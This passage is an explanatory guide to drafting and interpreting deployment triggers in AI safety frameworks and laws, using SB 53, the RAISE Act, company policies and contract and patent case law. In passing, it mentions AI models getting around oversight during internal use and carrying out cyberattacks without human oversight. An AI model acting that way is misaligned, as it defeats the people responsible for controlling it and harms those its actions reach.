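# How to define "deployed", "released" and "internal use" in AI safety frameworks and laws

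## What a deployment trigger is and where it appears

Since 2023, AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. California and New York have since passed laws on the same subject. Many of the duties in these frameworks and laws take effect when a developer "deploys" or "releases" a particular model, or begins to "use it internally". By that point, the developer must have published a report, put safeguards in place or told a regulator. A deployment trigger is the wording that specifies which event brings a duty into force.

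METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve company frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. Readers need to know when deployment starts to tell when the deployment conditions in those nine frameworks apply.

### From checkpoint to finished product

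Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output). The developer picks one as a candidate and tests it, measuring what it can do and trying to make it misbehave. Internal use begins when other staff start using the model for the company's own work, such as writing software, often while testing is still going on. It can look much like testing, since an engineer who writes real code with a new model also finds out how good the model is.

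Developers tend to give outsiders access in stages, starting with a small group. Outside testers, such as a government institute or a specialist evaluation firm, examine the model and report back. Selected partners, usually a few business customers under contract, use it in their own operations. A public preview opens the model to a wider group under a label such as "experimental" or "beta". General availability follows when any eligible customer can use the model as a finished product. Some developers also publish the weights, after which anyone can copy, run and alter the model on their own machines and the developer has no practical way to withdraw it. All of these steps, including outside testing, are external deployment in the broad sense of making a model available to anyone outside the developer.

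The stages don't have a fixed order. A model can skip one, be in two at once, or stop partway. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as they are in use. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", which might cover a company tester's access. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

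### An invented release history

The history below is invented and serves as a test case for wording. Its "coding agent" is a model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision.

| Day | What happens | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer finishes the checkpoint | Training checkpoint |
| 10 | 40 staff start using the model as a coding agent | Internal use |
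| 25 | 1,500 staff are using it | Internal use |
| 40 | Twelve partner companies get access | Selected partners |
| 60 | A public preview opens | Public preview |
| 90 | Any eligible customer can buy access | General availability |

The developer uses no outside testers and never publishes the weights.

Suppose this developer has promised to publish a risk assessment "before release". Its lawyers can argue that release means day 90, when the finished product goes on sale. A member of the public who has used the preview since day 60 will say it means day 60, and a critic can point out that twelve other companies have had the model since day 40. If the promise had covered any use of the model, the assessment would have been due by day 10, 80 days before the lawyers' date. If the risk is that a coding agent damages the developer's own systems, most of the exposure that the assessment was meant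 to inform will have happened before day 90.

### The six parts of a trigger

A trigger has up to six parts: who acts, which model, what event, what threshold, by when, and with what exceptions. The table gives a real clause for each part. The threshold clause comes from Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other five come from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The bill's full text is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies.

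| Part | Real clause |
| --- | --- |
| Who acts | "a large frontier developer" |
| Which model | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
| What event | "make a frontier model available to a third party" |
| What threshold | "significantly more capable" |
| By when | "Before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" |
| With what exceptions | "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" |

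A deployment trigger often covers fewer developers than it seems to. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they deploy a new model, but only large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

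SB 53 sets its model threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it months later without anyone training a new model.

Most people who argue about "release" have the event in mind. SB 53 and New York's equivalent law both use the third-party wording in the table. Under that wording, the event in the invented history happens on day 40, and access by 1,500 staff on day 25 does not count.

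A threshold narrows the duty to models that are capable or risky enough. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so reaching the threshold triggers the duty even without a release. Thresholds also cause disputes, such as the one in 2026 between OpenAI and its critics over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

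A deadline depends on when it starts running as well as on its length. SB 53's "before, or concurrently with" lets a developer publish its report at the moment it opens access. For internal models, Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly. In the invented history, staff start work with the model on day 10. If the developer makes its determination on day 35, the analysis is due on day 65, five days into the public preview, unless the preview has already triggered the separate duty for public deployment. If it never makes that determination, the 30 days never begin. Small uncertainties about timing also matter. The October 2024 entry in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) records a round of evaluations that finished three days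 after a three-month interval had run out. The company responded by clarifying what it called the "ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval" and lengthening the interval to six months.

Exceptions can apply to any of the other parts. The one in the table excludes an event, since access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. New York's law, in the text of New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also excludes certain actors, namely accredited colleges and universities in the state so far as they are doing academic research on AI models.

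### Four kinds of instrument

The force of a trigger word depends heavily on the type of document it appears in. It is weakest in a voluntary pledge, a public promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

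Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic made a pledge that depends directly on a release term. It paused the "general release" of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) puts it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Taken literally, the pause would block what happens on day 90 of the invented history but not what happens on days 10, 25 and 40. Whether it would block day 60 is unclear. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, uses a different term when it mentions the company's long support for risk assessment rules on "commercially released" models. A free preview could be a general release without being a commercial one.

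A company safety framework is more detailed than a pledge, and the company usually maintains it in numbered versions. Anthropic calls its own framework "voluntary" and can rewrite it. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 was still at the top of its version list on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who accuses a company of breaking its framework first has to establish which version applied on the day of the alleged breach.

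When a statute makes a company follow its own framework, wording that its policy team wrote for a blog audience can come before a judge. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does the same. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The state's code gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Under the amended text, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

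GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for both state laws, but a company's best-known framework may not be the document the law enforces. Anthropic notes in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words and deals with SB 53's definition in "separate compliance frameworks". A critic who quotes the well-known policy may therefore be quoting a document that the statute covers only in part or not at all.

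A statute can also set its own trigger. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or while deploying a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a company can't avoid this duty by editing its framework. Both state laws contain this kind of duty alongside the duty to follow the framework, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that they mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports. SB 53 does leave large developers to explain how they apply part of the trigger, by requiring them to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

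### Ambiguity and vagueness

Ambiguity is one of two ways wording can fail, and each needs a different fix. A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out a problem after publication, and Anthropic explained in April 2026 that the phrase could mean either that AI capabilities overall were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. A company could meet the second test and fall well short of the first, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic adopted the first reading in version 3.1, which removed this ambiguity.

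A vague text has one meaning but no clear line where it stops applying. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Everyone knows roughly what "extensively" means. Use by 40 staff on day 10 is probably not extensive, and use by 1,500 on day 25 probably is, at least in a company of 3,000, but it is unclear whether use by 300 would count. It is also unclear what to measure, because 40 engineers who run coding agents day and night may get more work out of the model than 1,500 colleagues who open it once a week.

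A drafter can fix an ambiguous term by choosing one of its readings. To fix a vague term, the drafter has to draw a line or name someone who will, and that line can itself be ambiguous. For example, "used by more than 500 staff" is far less vague than "used extensively", but it leaves unclear whether contractors count as staff.

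## Working out who will interpret the text, and by which rules

Whether a word is clear depends partly on who is reading it. A judge in one American state may consider the emails behind a contract, while a judge in another state would refuse to look at them. A regulator starts from the definitions in its statute, and a critic on social media starts from ordinary English. So before choosing a trigger word, a drafter needs to know which document will govern and who will make the final decision about what it means.

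### Which document binds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its "own frontier AI framework", but a company may have several documents that look like one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework for SB 53. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act. OpenAI also keeps its older and better-known Preparedness Framework, which it warns may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is likewise separate from the company's compliance documents for SB 53.

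Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 define "catastrophic risk" very differently. Anthropic's policy uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53 uses it for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Such an attack could cause $2 billion of damage, which would exceed SB 53's threshold but fall far short of destabilising global systems. If a company promised to assess "catastrophic risk" before deployment in two documents that use these different definitions, the same assessment could fulfil one promise and break the other.

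"Deploy" has a similar problem, even within a single document. SB 53 defines the word to require access by a third party, but only "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the statute's own sections. OpenAI's framework doesn't define it. The introduction applies the framework to models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", where the internal cases are those that involve a model getting around oversight. Under a later provision, a model with acceptable risk may be approved for internal use "and may be deployed", as though deployment were separate from internal use. The framework also commits OpenAI to evaluate covered models "before deployment".

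In the invented release history, that commitment could be due on day 40, when partners get access, or on day 10, when staff start working with the model. OpenAI could argue that it wrote the framework to satisfy SB 53, so "deployment" should have the statute's meaning. A critic could answer that the framework expressly adopts the statute's definitions of "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", but not its definition of "deploy". Even if the critic is right, the day 10 evaluation might only have to cover the risk of the model evading oversight.

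A prosecutor might argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a frontier AI framework, whatever OpenAI labels it. SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, defines such a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that description. OpenAI also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment, so the prosecutor could argue that the binding document incorporates part of it. OpenAI probably has the better case, since the statute calls for "a" framework and the company has named one. But it could have removed the doubt by stating whether the cross-reference adds any obligations.

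SB 53 can still apply to what a developer says about a policy it keeps outside its statutory framework. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could break that rule without breaking its statutory framework.

The table shows who can usually go to court or impose a penalty over each kind of text, and how they will read it.

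| Text | Who can enforce it | How they will read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with a customer or partner | The customer or partner | Contract rules of the governing state |
| SB 53's own triggers | California's Attorney General | Rules for statutes |
| Framework that SB 53 makes binding | California's Attorney General | Unsettled |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Wording, context and purpose |
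| Voluntary policy or pledge | Usually nobody, except over misleading statements | As a reasonable reader would take it |

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. A critic who thinks a company has broken its framework can complain, publish and lobby, but can't argue their own reading of it before a judge in a penalty case.

### How courts read a contract

Suppose the developer in the invented history signed a contract with one of its twelve partners that promised a risk report "before release". The partner got access on day 40 and the report on day 85, five days before general availability. Was the report late?

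American courts often draw on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law published in 1981. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Sections 200 to 206 cover interpretation and gaps in an agreement. Under section 201, if both sides meant the same thing by "release", that meaning governs, even if an outsider would read the word differently. If the developer knew that the partner meant day 40, and the partner had no reason to suspect that the developer meant something else, the partner's meaning governs. If neither side knew or had reason to know of the other's meaning, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and they may have no agreement on the point.

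Litigants seldom admit to a shared meaning, so the judge has to work from the evidence, starting with the ordinary sense of the word. Under Section 202, a word usually takes its generally prevailing meaning, or its technical meaning if it is a technical term used in its technical field. This doesn't help much with "released", because the word can mean making a film available to the public or giving a software build to one customer.

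The rest of the document may help more. If the contract uses "general availability" in another clause, the partner can argue that the developer had a term for what happened on day 90 and chose a different one for this promise. OpenAI's framework leaves room for such arguments because it uses "deployment", "launch" and "release" without defining any of them, so a reader may think they refer to three different events when the drafter meant only one.

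Whether the judge may then look outside the document depends on the state. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor replacing a steam turbine's cover had promised to indemnify the utility against "all loss" connected with the work. The cover fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that the parties meant the clause to apply only to claims by outsiders, but the trial judge refused to consider it because the language seemed plain. California's Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge must admit such evidence if it supports a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible". The court reasoned that language that seems plain to a judge may not have seemed plain to the people who signed the contract.

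New York's highest court took nearly the opposite view in *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990). A contract to sell land let either party cancel if a lawsuit over the property had not ended by a certain date. The sellers cancelled, and the buyer wanted to use outside evidence to prove that the clause existed only for the buyer's benefit. The court refused to consider that evidence because "either party" was clear, and a party cannot use outside evidence to create an ambiguity in a complete and clear document.

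An email in which the developer's negotiator told the partner "you'll have the report before you get access" could therefore decide the case in California. In New York, the partner would first have to persuade the judge that "release" was ambiguous on its face, which it probably could. If the contract used a more precise term, such as "general availability as defined in Schedule 1", the New York court would probably ignore the email, while the California court would at least consider it. California's approach makes it harder for a party to exploit a drafting mistake, but a federal appeals court complained in *Trident Center v. Connecticut General* (1988) that it leaves even careful drafting open to attack. A drafter under California law should assume that a court may read the negotiating emails.

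How the parties act after signing is also strong evidence. If the developer had supplied reports for two earlier models before this partner got access, and the partner had accepted them as due at that point, that pattern would carry great weight under section 202. The rule fits a public safety framework less well, because there is no second party to accept or object. Still, a company that published its assessments before each of three previews would have to explain the change if it argued at the fourth that a preview isn't a release.

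Section 203 gives the most weight to express terms, then to conduct under the contract, then to the parties' earlier dealings, and last to trade usage, the way people in an industry normally use a term. The AI industry hasn't settled on a usage anyway, and most of the legal texts that Stix and colleagues reviewed leave "deploy" open to a wide reading.

A court reads unclear words against the party that wrote them only when other methods of interpretation leave the question open. This rule is called contra proferentem. Section 206 of the Restatement contains a version of it, and section 1654 of California's Civil Code directs courts to read remaining uncertainty against the party who caused it. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court treated the rule as a last resort for cases in which the parties' intent cannot be found. In a contract case, an AI company can therefore make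 every other argument about an unclear phrase in its framework before the rule applies, although critics sometimes assume that any such phrase automatically counts against the company.

### What is chicken?

Contract courses often teach these steps through *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a federal case in New York. A Swiss company had ordered frozen American "chicken" in two sizes, and the larger birds turned out to be old stewing chickens. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken of the right weight and grade.

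Judge Henry Friendly began with the word "chicken" and found that dictionaries supported both sides. The buyer argued from the rest of the contract that the smaller birds, at one and a half to two pounds, could only be young, so the larger ones under the same heading should be young as well. Friendly was not persuaded. The contract also referred to government inspection and grading, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken, which helped the seller.

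He then looked at the negotiations. The parties had corresponded mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it had done so to avoid the German *Huhn*, which covers both broilers and stewing birds. This argument was weakened by the seller's evidence that the buyer's agent, when asked what kind of chickens he wanted, had said "any kind" and agreed that "chicken" meant *Huhn*.

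The evidence on trade usage was divided. One of the buyer's witnesses was sure that "chicken" meant a broiler, but in his own business he wrote "broiler" when he wanted broilers and "fowl" when he wanted older birds. A witness for the seller testified that "chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey". The seller was also new to the poultry trade, so the buyer had to show either that the seller knew of the narrow usage or that it was so well known that the seller must have known of it.

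The price also supported the seller's reading. The contract price for the larger birds was 33 cents a pound when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the buyer had no reason to think the seller intended to lose money. The seller also pointed out that the buyer had let the second shipment go ahead after complaining about the first. Friendly gave this no weight in deciding the meaning, because the buyer had insisted on its own reading throughout.

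Friendly ruled against the buyer because it had the burden of proving the narrower meaning of "chicken" and had not done so. He did not find that the word always includes stewing birds.

Most of the reasoning in the chicken case also applies to "deployment". A company that argues for the narrow, public-launch meaning will have its own careful usage quoted against it, as happened to the witness who said "broiler" when he meant broilers. OpenAI writes "deployed externally" when it wants to be exact, which suggests that "deployed" alone might be wider. But the burden of proof would normally fall on whoever alleges a breach, usually the partner, the critic or the regulator. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company wins unless a court applies the rule that ambiguous text is read against its drafter, which Judge Friendly did not use in that case.

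### How courts read a statute

A statute has no negotiating parties whose shared understanding a judge could look for, so its definitions matter more. Courts normally treat a definition that uses "means" as complete, while "includes" usually introduces examples and leaves room for more. SB 53 says that "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so use by the 1,500 staff who are using the model by day 25 of the invented history falls outside the definition, even if every engineer at the company calls this deployment. If the legislature had written "includes" instead, the Attorney General could have argued that heavy internal use also counted.

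When a text defines a word, the definition applies even if readers would strongly expect the word to mean something else. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an employee lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to his managers. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the US Supreme Court held that he was not one under the provision he relied on, because the statute defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

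Courts give undefined words their ordinary meaning, read in context. In *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether a law that let courts award the costs of "interpreters" covered the translation of documents. It held that the law did not, because an interpreter ordinarily works with speech, even though some people also use the word for someone who translates documents.

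SB 53 requires a transparency report for "deploying" a new model, and the report must give the model's "release date", which the law doesn't define. Courts tend to presume that a legislature which uses two different words means two different things. In the invented history, the report is due by day 40. If "release date" also means day 40, the developer enters that date. If it means public launch, the developer has to forecast a launch that comes on day 60 or day 90, and may get the date wrong. The deadline is the same under both readings because it depends on "deploying", but a drafter could have avoided the ambiguity by using one word.

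Courts traditionally read criminal statutes narrowly when real doubt remains about their meaning, so that nobody is punished under an unclear law. SB 53, however, carries only civil penalties and contains an instruction to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court noted that the narrow approach had generally been kept for criminal statutes, and held that a ban on discharging toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water" could cover lead that leached from household taps. A judge might therefore not resolve every doubt in favour of a company facing an SB 53 penalty.

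It may still argue that it had no fair warning. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts.

Official guidance could reduce uncertainty before anyone goes to court. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that the alternative is years of guesswork and conflicting rulings. Curl puts some hope in California's Department of Technology, which he says can update the definition of "frontier model". Under the statute, however, the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which it must do each year from 2027. The definitions it must review include "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "deploy".

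EU courts give more weight to a law's purpose from the start. The Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that a provision of EU law must be read in its context and in the light of the law's objectives, and that its different language versions are equally authentic. A fine distinction in English between "release" and "make available" may be lost in translation into German or Polish. The focus on purpose also makes labels less reliable. If the purpose of a duty is to have a model's risks assessed before the public is exposed to them, calling a launch a "preview" is a weak reason to postpone the assessment.

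Both approaches apply to OpenAI's framework. Under it, OpenAI's US operating company is responsible for compliance with California's law, and its Irish subsidiary for compliance with the EU code. EU regulators could interpret a phrase more broadly where a Californian judge would treat it as a narrow commitment.

### A private document with public force

A company writes its own safety framework without negotiating it with anyone, and in California a statute then makes following it a legal duty. No court appears to have decided whether to read such a framework as a contract or as part of the statute.

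There are good arguments for the contract approach. A private author chose the words and could have made them clearer, which is the situation the rule against the drafter was made for. Section 207 of the Restatement adds a preference for meanings that serve the public interest. *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975) is also a useful precedent. A baking company had agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order that barred it from "acquiring" other bakeries, and then acquired some. The company argued that each violation ended when the deal closed. The government argued that it continued for as long as the company kept what it had bought, so that penalties built up daily. The Supreme Court held that such orders should be construed basically as contracts, looked at the circumstances and the technical meaning of the words, and agreed with the government.

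But the baking company had negotiated its order with a regulator, whereas a developer doesn't negotiate its framework with anyone. That weakens every rule that depends on what two parties understood. The duty to comply also comes from SB 53 rather than an agreement, and a word should arguably mean the same thing in section 22757.12 and in the framework that the section enforces. Harsh reading could also lead developers to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely, if they expect every ambiguity to be resolved against them. SB 53 leaves them room to do so because it prescribes the subjects a framework must address but not most of the content.

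For most disputes, the choice of approach may matter less than it seems, because a judge would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read the framework as a whole and probably treat SB 53's definitions as part of the context. The choice matters more when the evidence is evenly balanced. Contract doctrine would then favour the Attorney General, because the company wrote the text. A court that treated the case mainly as one about penalties might favour the company, because the state shouldn't punish conduct that the rule did not clearly forbid. That argument would be awkward for the company, since it would be claiming that its own document did not give it fair warning. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would raise this question directly if it reached court.

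### What the good-faith defence covers

SB 53's rule against false or misleading statements exempts a statement only if the developer made it honestly and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption may therefore not protect a company that honestly misread its own framework, because its statement must also have been reasonable.

The good-faith defence begins with the words "This subdivision", so it applies only to subdivision (e), which covers statements. There is no good-faith exception to the duty to comply with the framework in subdivision (a) or the duty to publish a transparency report in subdivision (c).

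Suppose the developer in the invented history is large enough for SB 53's penalties to apply, and its framework requires a safety review "before deployment". The developer takes "deployment" to mean public deployment, so it gives the twelve partners access on day 40 without a review and announces on day 45 that it has followed its framework. The Attorney General disagrees with that reading, and so does a court. If the developer's reading was honest and reasonable, the announcement on day 45 is protected. But the missing review on day 40 is still a failure to comply with the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

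Good faith might help the developer in less direct ways. The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", and a judge could well think an honest mistake less severe than a deliberate one. The developer can also argue that its reading was correct, in which case it needs no defence. A dated note from before day 40 explaining why "deployment" did not include partners would support both arguments, and the statement defence itself, far better than an explanation written after the complaint arrived.

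One could defend the legislature's choice on the grounds that if sincere misreading excused non-compliance, every vague phrase in a framework would become a partial exemption, and the companies with the vaguest frameworks would gain most. The drawback is that a company can act reasonably, tell the truth about what it did and still owe a penalty.

### Informal promises and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Many AI commitments are made in blog posts, interviews and emails rather than in a contract or statutory framework. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, was a well-funded attempt to enforce such promises. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused its leaders of abandoning the non-profit purpose of the gift.

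There was no signed agreement setting out the promises. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake". The following month she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous commentary, quotes her reasons at length. She found it "debatable" whether the emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust, and called Musk's chance of success a "toss-up". The emails contained reassurances about OpenAI's altruistic motives, but evidence also suggested that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

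The rulings of May 2025 are more useful to a drafter. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) held that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 did not make an express contract, but let Musk continue with a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) pointed out that this was a low bar, because the court was asking only whether Musk had plausibly alleged a claim. The court had yet to decide whether OpenAI had broken any implied contract.

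Musk's false-advertising claim failed at the same stage because he could not have relied on the statement at issue. OpenAI published it in December 2015, promising to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By Musk's own account, he had agreed to provide funding that June and had helped to write the statement. Reliance matters to anyone who hopes to enforce a public pledge, but most readers of a safety pledge face a different difficulty. California's false-advertising law requires a loss of money or property, and they have neither paid nor lost anything because of the pledge. A business that bought access to a model because of a published safety promise would be better placed to sue than a researcher who only believed it.

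The case gradually narrowed. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in October 2025, addressed four claims, none of them for breach of contract. In January 2026 the judge allowed the charitable-trust claim to go to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk said he had made his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and would be open source. Reuters reported that on 24 April the judge dismissed the fraud claims at Musk's suggestion, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

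After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found on 18 May that Musk had missed a three-year limit for suing. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claims were dismissed as "untimely". The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jurors had to answer only two of the eight questions on their form. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

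Musk lost because he sued too late. The court never decided whether informal AI promises are enforceable, so the verdict doesn't prove that they aren't. The court also didn't decide what "open source" would have required, or for which models, although that was one of the two promises Musk went to trial on. Vague promises increase the risk of suing too late, since a person who can't tell which event would break a promise may also not notice when the time for suing has begun to run.

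## What courts have done with "use", "on sale" and "publication"

Courts have said almost nothing about when an AI model counts as released. They have dealt with the same question about other products for well over a century, because patents, copyrights and licence fees can all depend on the date a product was released. These cases would not bind a judge interpreting "deployed" in SB 53 or a safety framework, but lawyers on both sides would probably cite them.

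### Testing in public

For much of the nineteenth century, American inventors could lose the right to a patent if their invention had been "in public use or on sale" with their consent for more than two years before they applied. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the phrase "public use" in *Elizabeth v. Pavement Company* (1878, often dated 1877). In 1848, Samuel Nicholson laid about 75 feet of a wooden street pavement he had invented beside a toll-gate on a busy road out of Boston. Wagons carrying five or six tons used it for six years before he applied for a patent. The patent's owner later sued the city of Elizabeth, New Jersey, and its contractors for copying the design. The defendants argued that Nicholson had put the pavement into public use long before he applied.

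The court accepted that the use was public "in one sense" but held that the invention was not in public use, because Nicholson was still finding out whether the pavement would last. He had paid for it himself and kept control of the design. He came almost daily to examine it, struck it with his cane and asked the toll-collector how people liked it. If Boston had laid the same pavement in other streets with his consent, the court would have called that public use.

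Lawyers call this the experimental-use doctrine. An inventor can rely on it even if outsiders benefit from the test. In the court's example, the inventor of a new grist-mill can let neighbours bring grain to be ground and still be only testing the machine.

Henry Root made the same argument to the U.S. Supreme Court fourteen years later, in *Root v. Third Avenue Railroad Company*, and lost. Root had invented a way of building cable railways and used it for a two-mile, $418,000 line in San Francisco, which carried paying passengers from April 1878. He applied for a patent in September 1881 and argued that the line had been an experiment until then, since only years of traffic could show whether the structure would hold. But he had told nobody at the company that ran the line about his doubts, and he had handed the line over without keeping any control of it as an inventor. When he noticed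 signs in 1879 that the ironwork was coming loose in the concrete, he neither investigated nor changed anything.

Payment does not explain why the two cases came out differently, because the Boston road charged tolls and the San Francisco line charged fares. The difference was that Nicholson had behaved like someone running a test and Root had not. A drafter who wants to exempt testing should therefore require evidence of a real test, such as written questions, recorded results and a named person who can stop the test or change the product.

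Courts could apply the same test to SB 53's exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. In Root's case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that the main purpose decides when a use is mainly for trade and profit and the experiment is incidental. In the invented release history, twelve partners get access on day 40. If they use the model for live customer work and nobody at the developer reads their reports, the facts look more like Root's case than Nicholson's. Labeling the access as testing would not help much, which is also why people argued over Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The earlier ruling also required inventors to give "full, unequivocal and convincing" proof that they had been experimenting. A drafter can likewise require the developer to prove that the exception applies.

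### One user can be enough

The U.S. Supreme Court also considered "public use" in *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), where only one person's use was in question. Samuel Barnes had heard a friend complain that the steel springs in her corsets kept breaking. He made her a better pair in 1855 and another in 1858. She wore the springs for years and later married him. Barnes applied for a patent in 1866.

The court held that her use was public because Barnes had given her the springs "without limitation or restriction, or injunction of secrecy", so she could have shown them to anyone or made copies to sell. He was also not testing them, because the design was already finished. Justice Miller dissented, saying he could not distinguish private use from public use if a small spring in one woman's corset, hidden under her clothes, was in public use. He thought the majority had removed the word "public"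 from the statute.

Miller's reading fits ordinary English better. The majority may have been influenced by the eleven years Barnes had waited, during which corset makers almost everywhere had adopted the design. Still, the ruling shows that drafters who write "public release" can't assume it will be read as release to many people. A clause should give a number if the number of recipients is meant to matter, and should describe the restrictions that keep a release private if the recipients' freedom to pass the thing on is meant to matter.

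### An order before the product exists

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the words "on sale" in *Pfaff v. Wells Electronics, Inc.* (1998), a case about a computer chip socket that Wayne Pfaff sold before he had made one. Congress had by then cut the inventor's grace period to one year. Pfaff applied for his patent on 19 April 1982, so any sale before 19 April 1981 would defeat it. Texas Instruments confirmed an order for 30,100 sockets, worth $91,155, on 8 April 1981, when Pfaff had only drawings. He did not fill the order until July.

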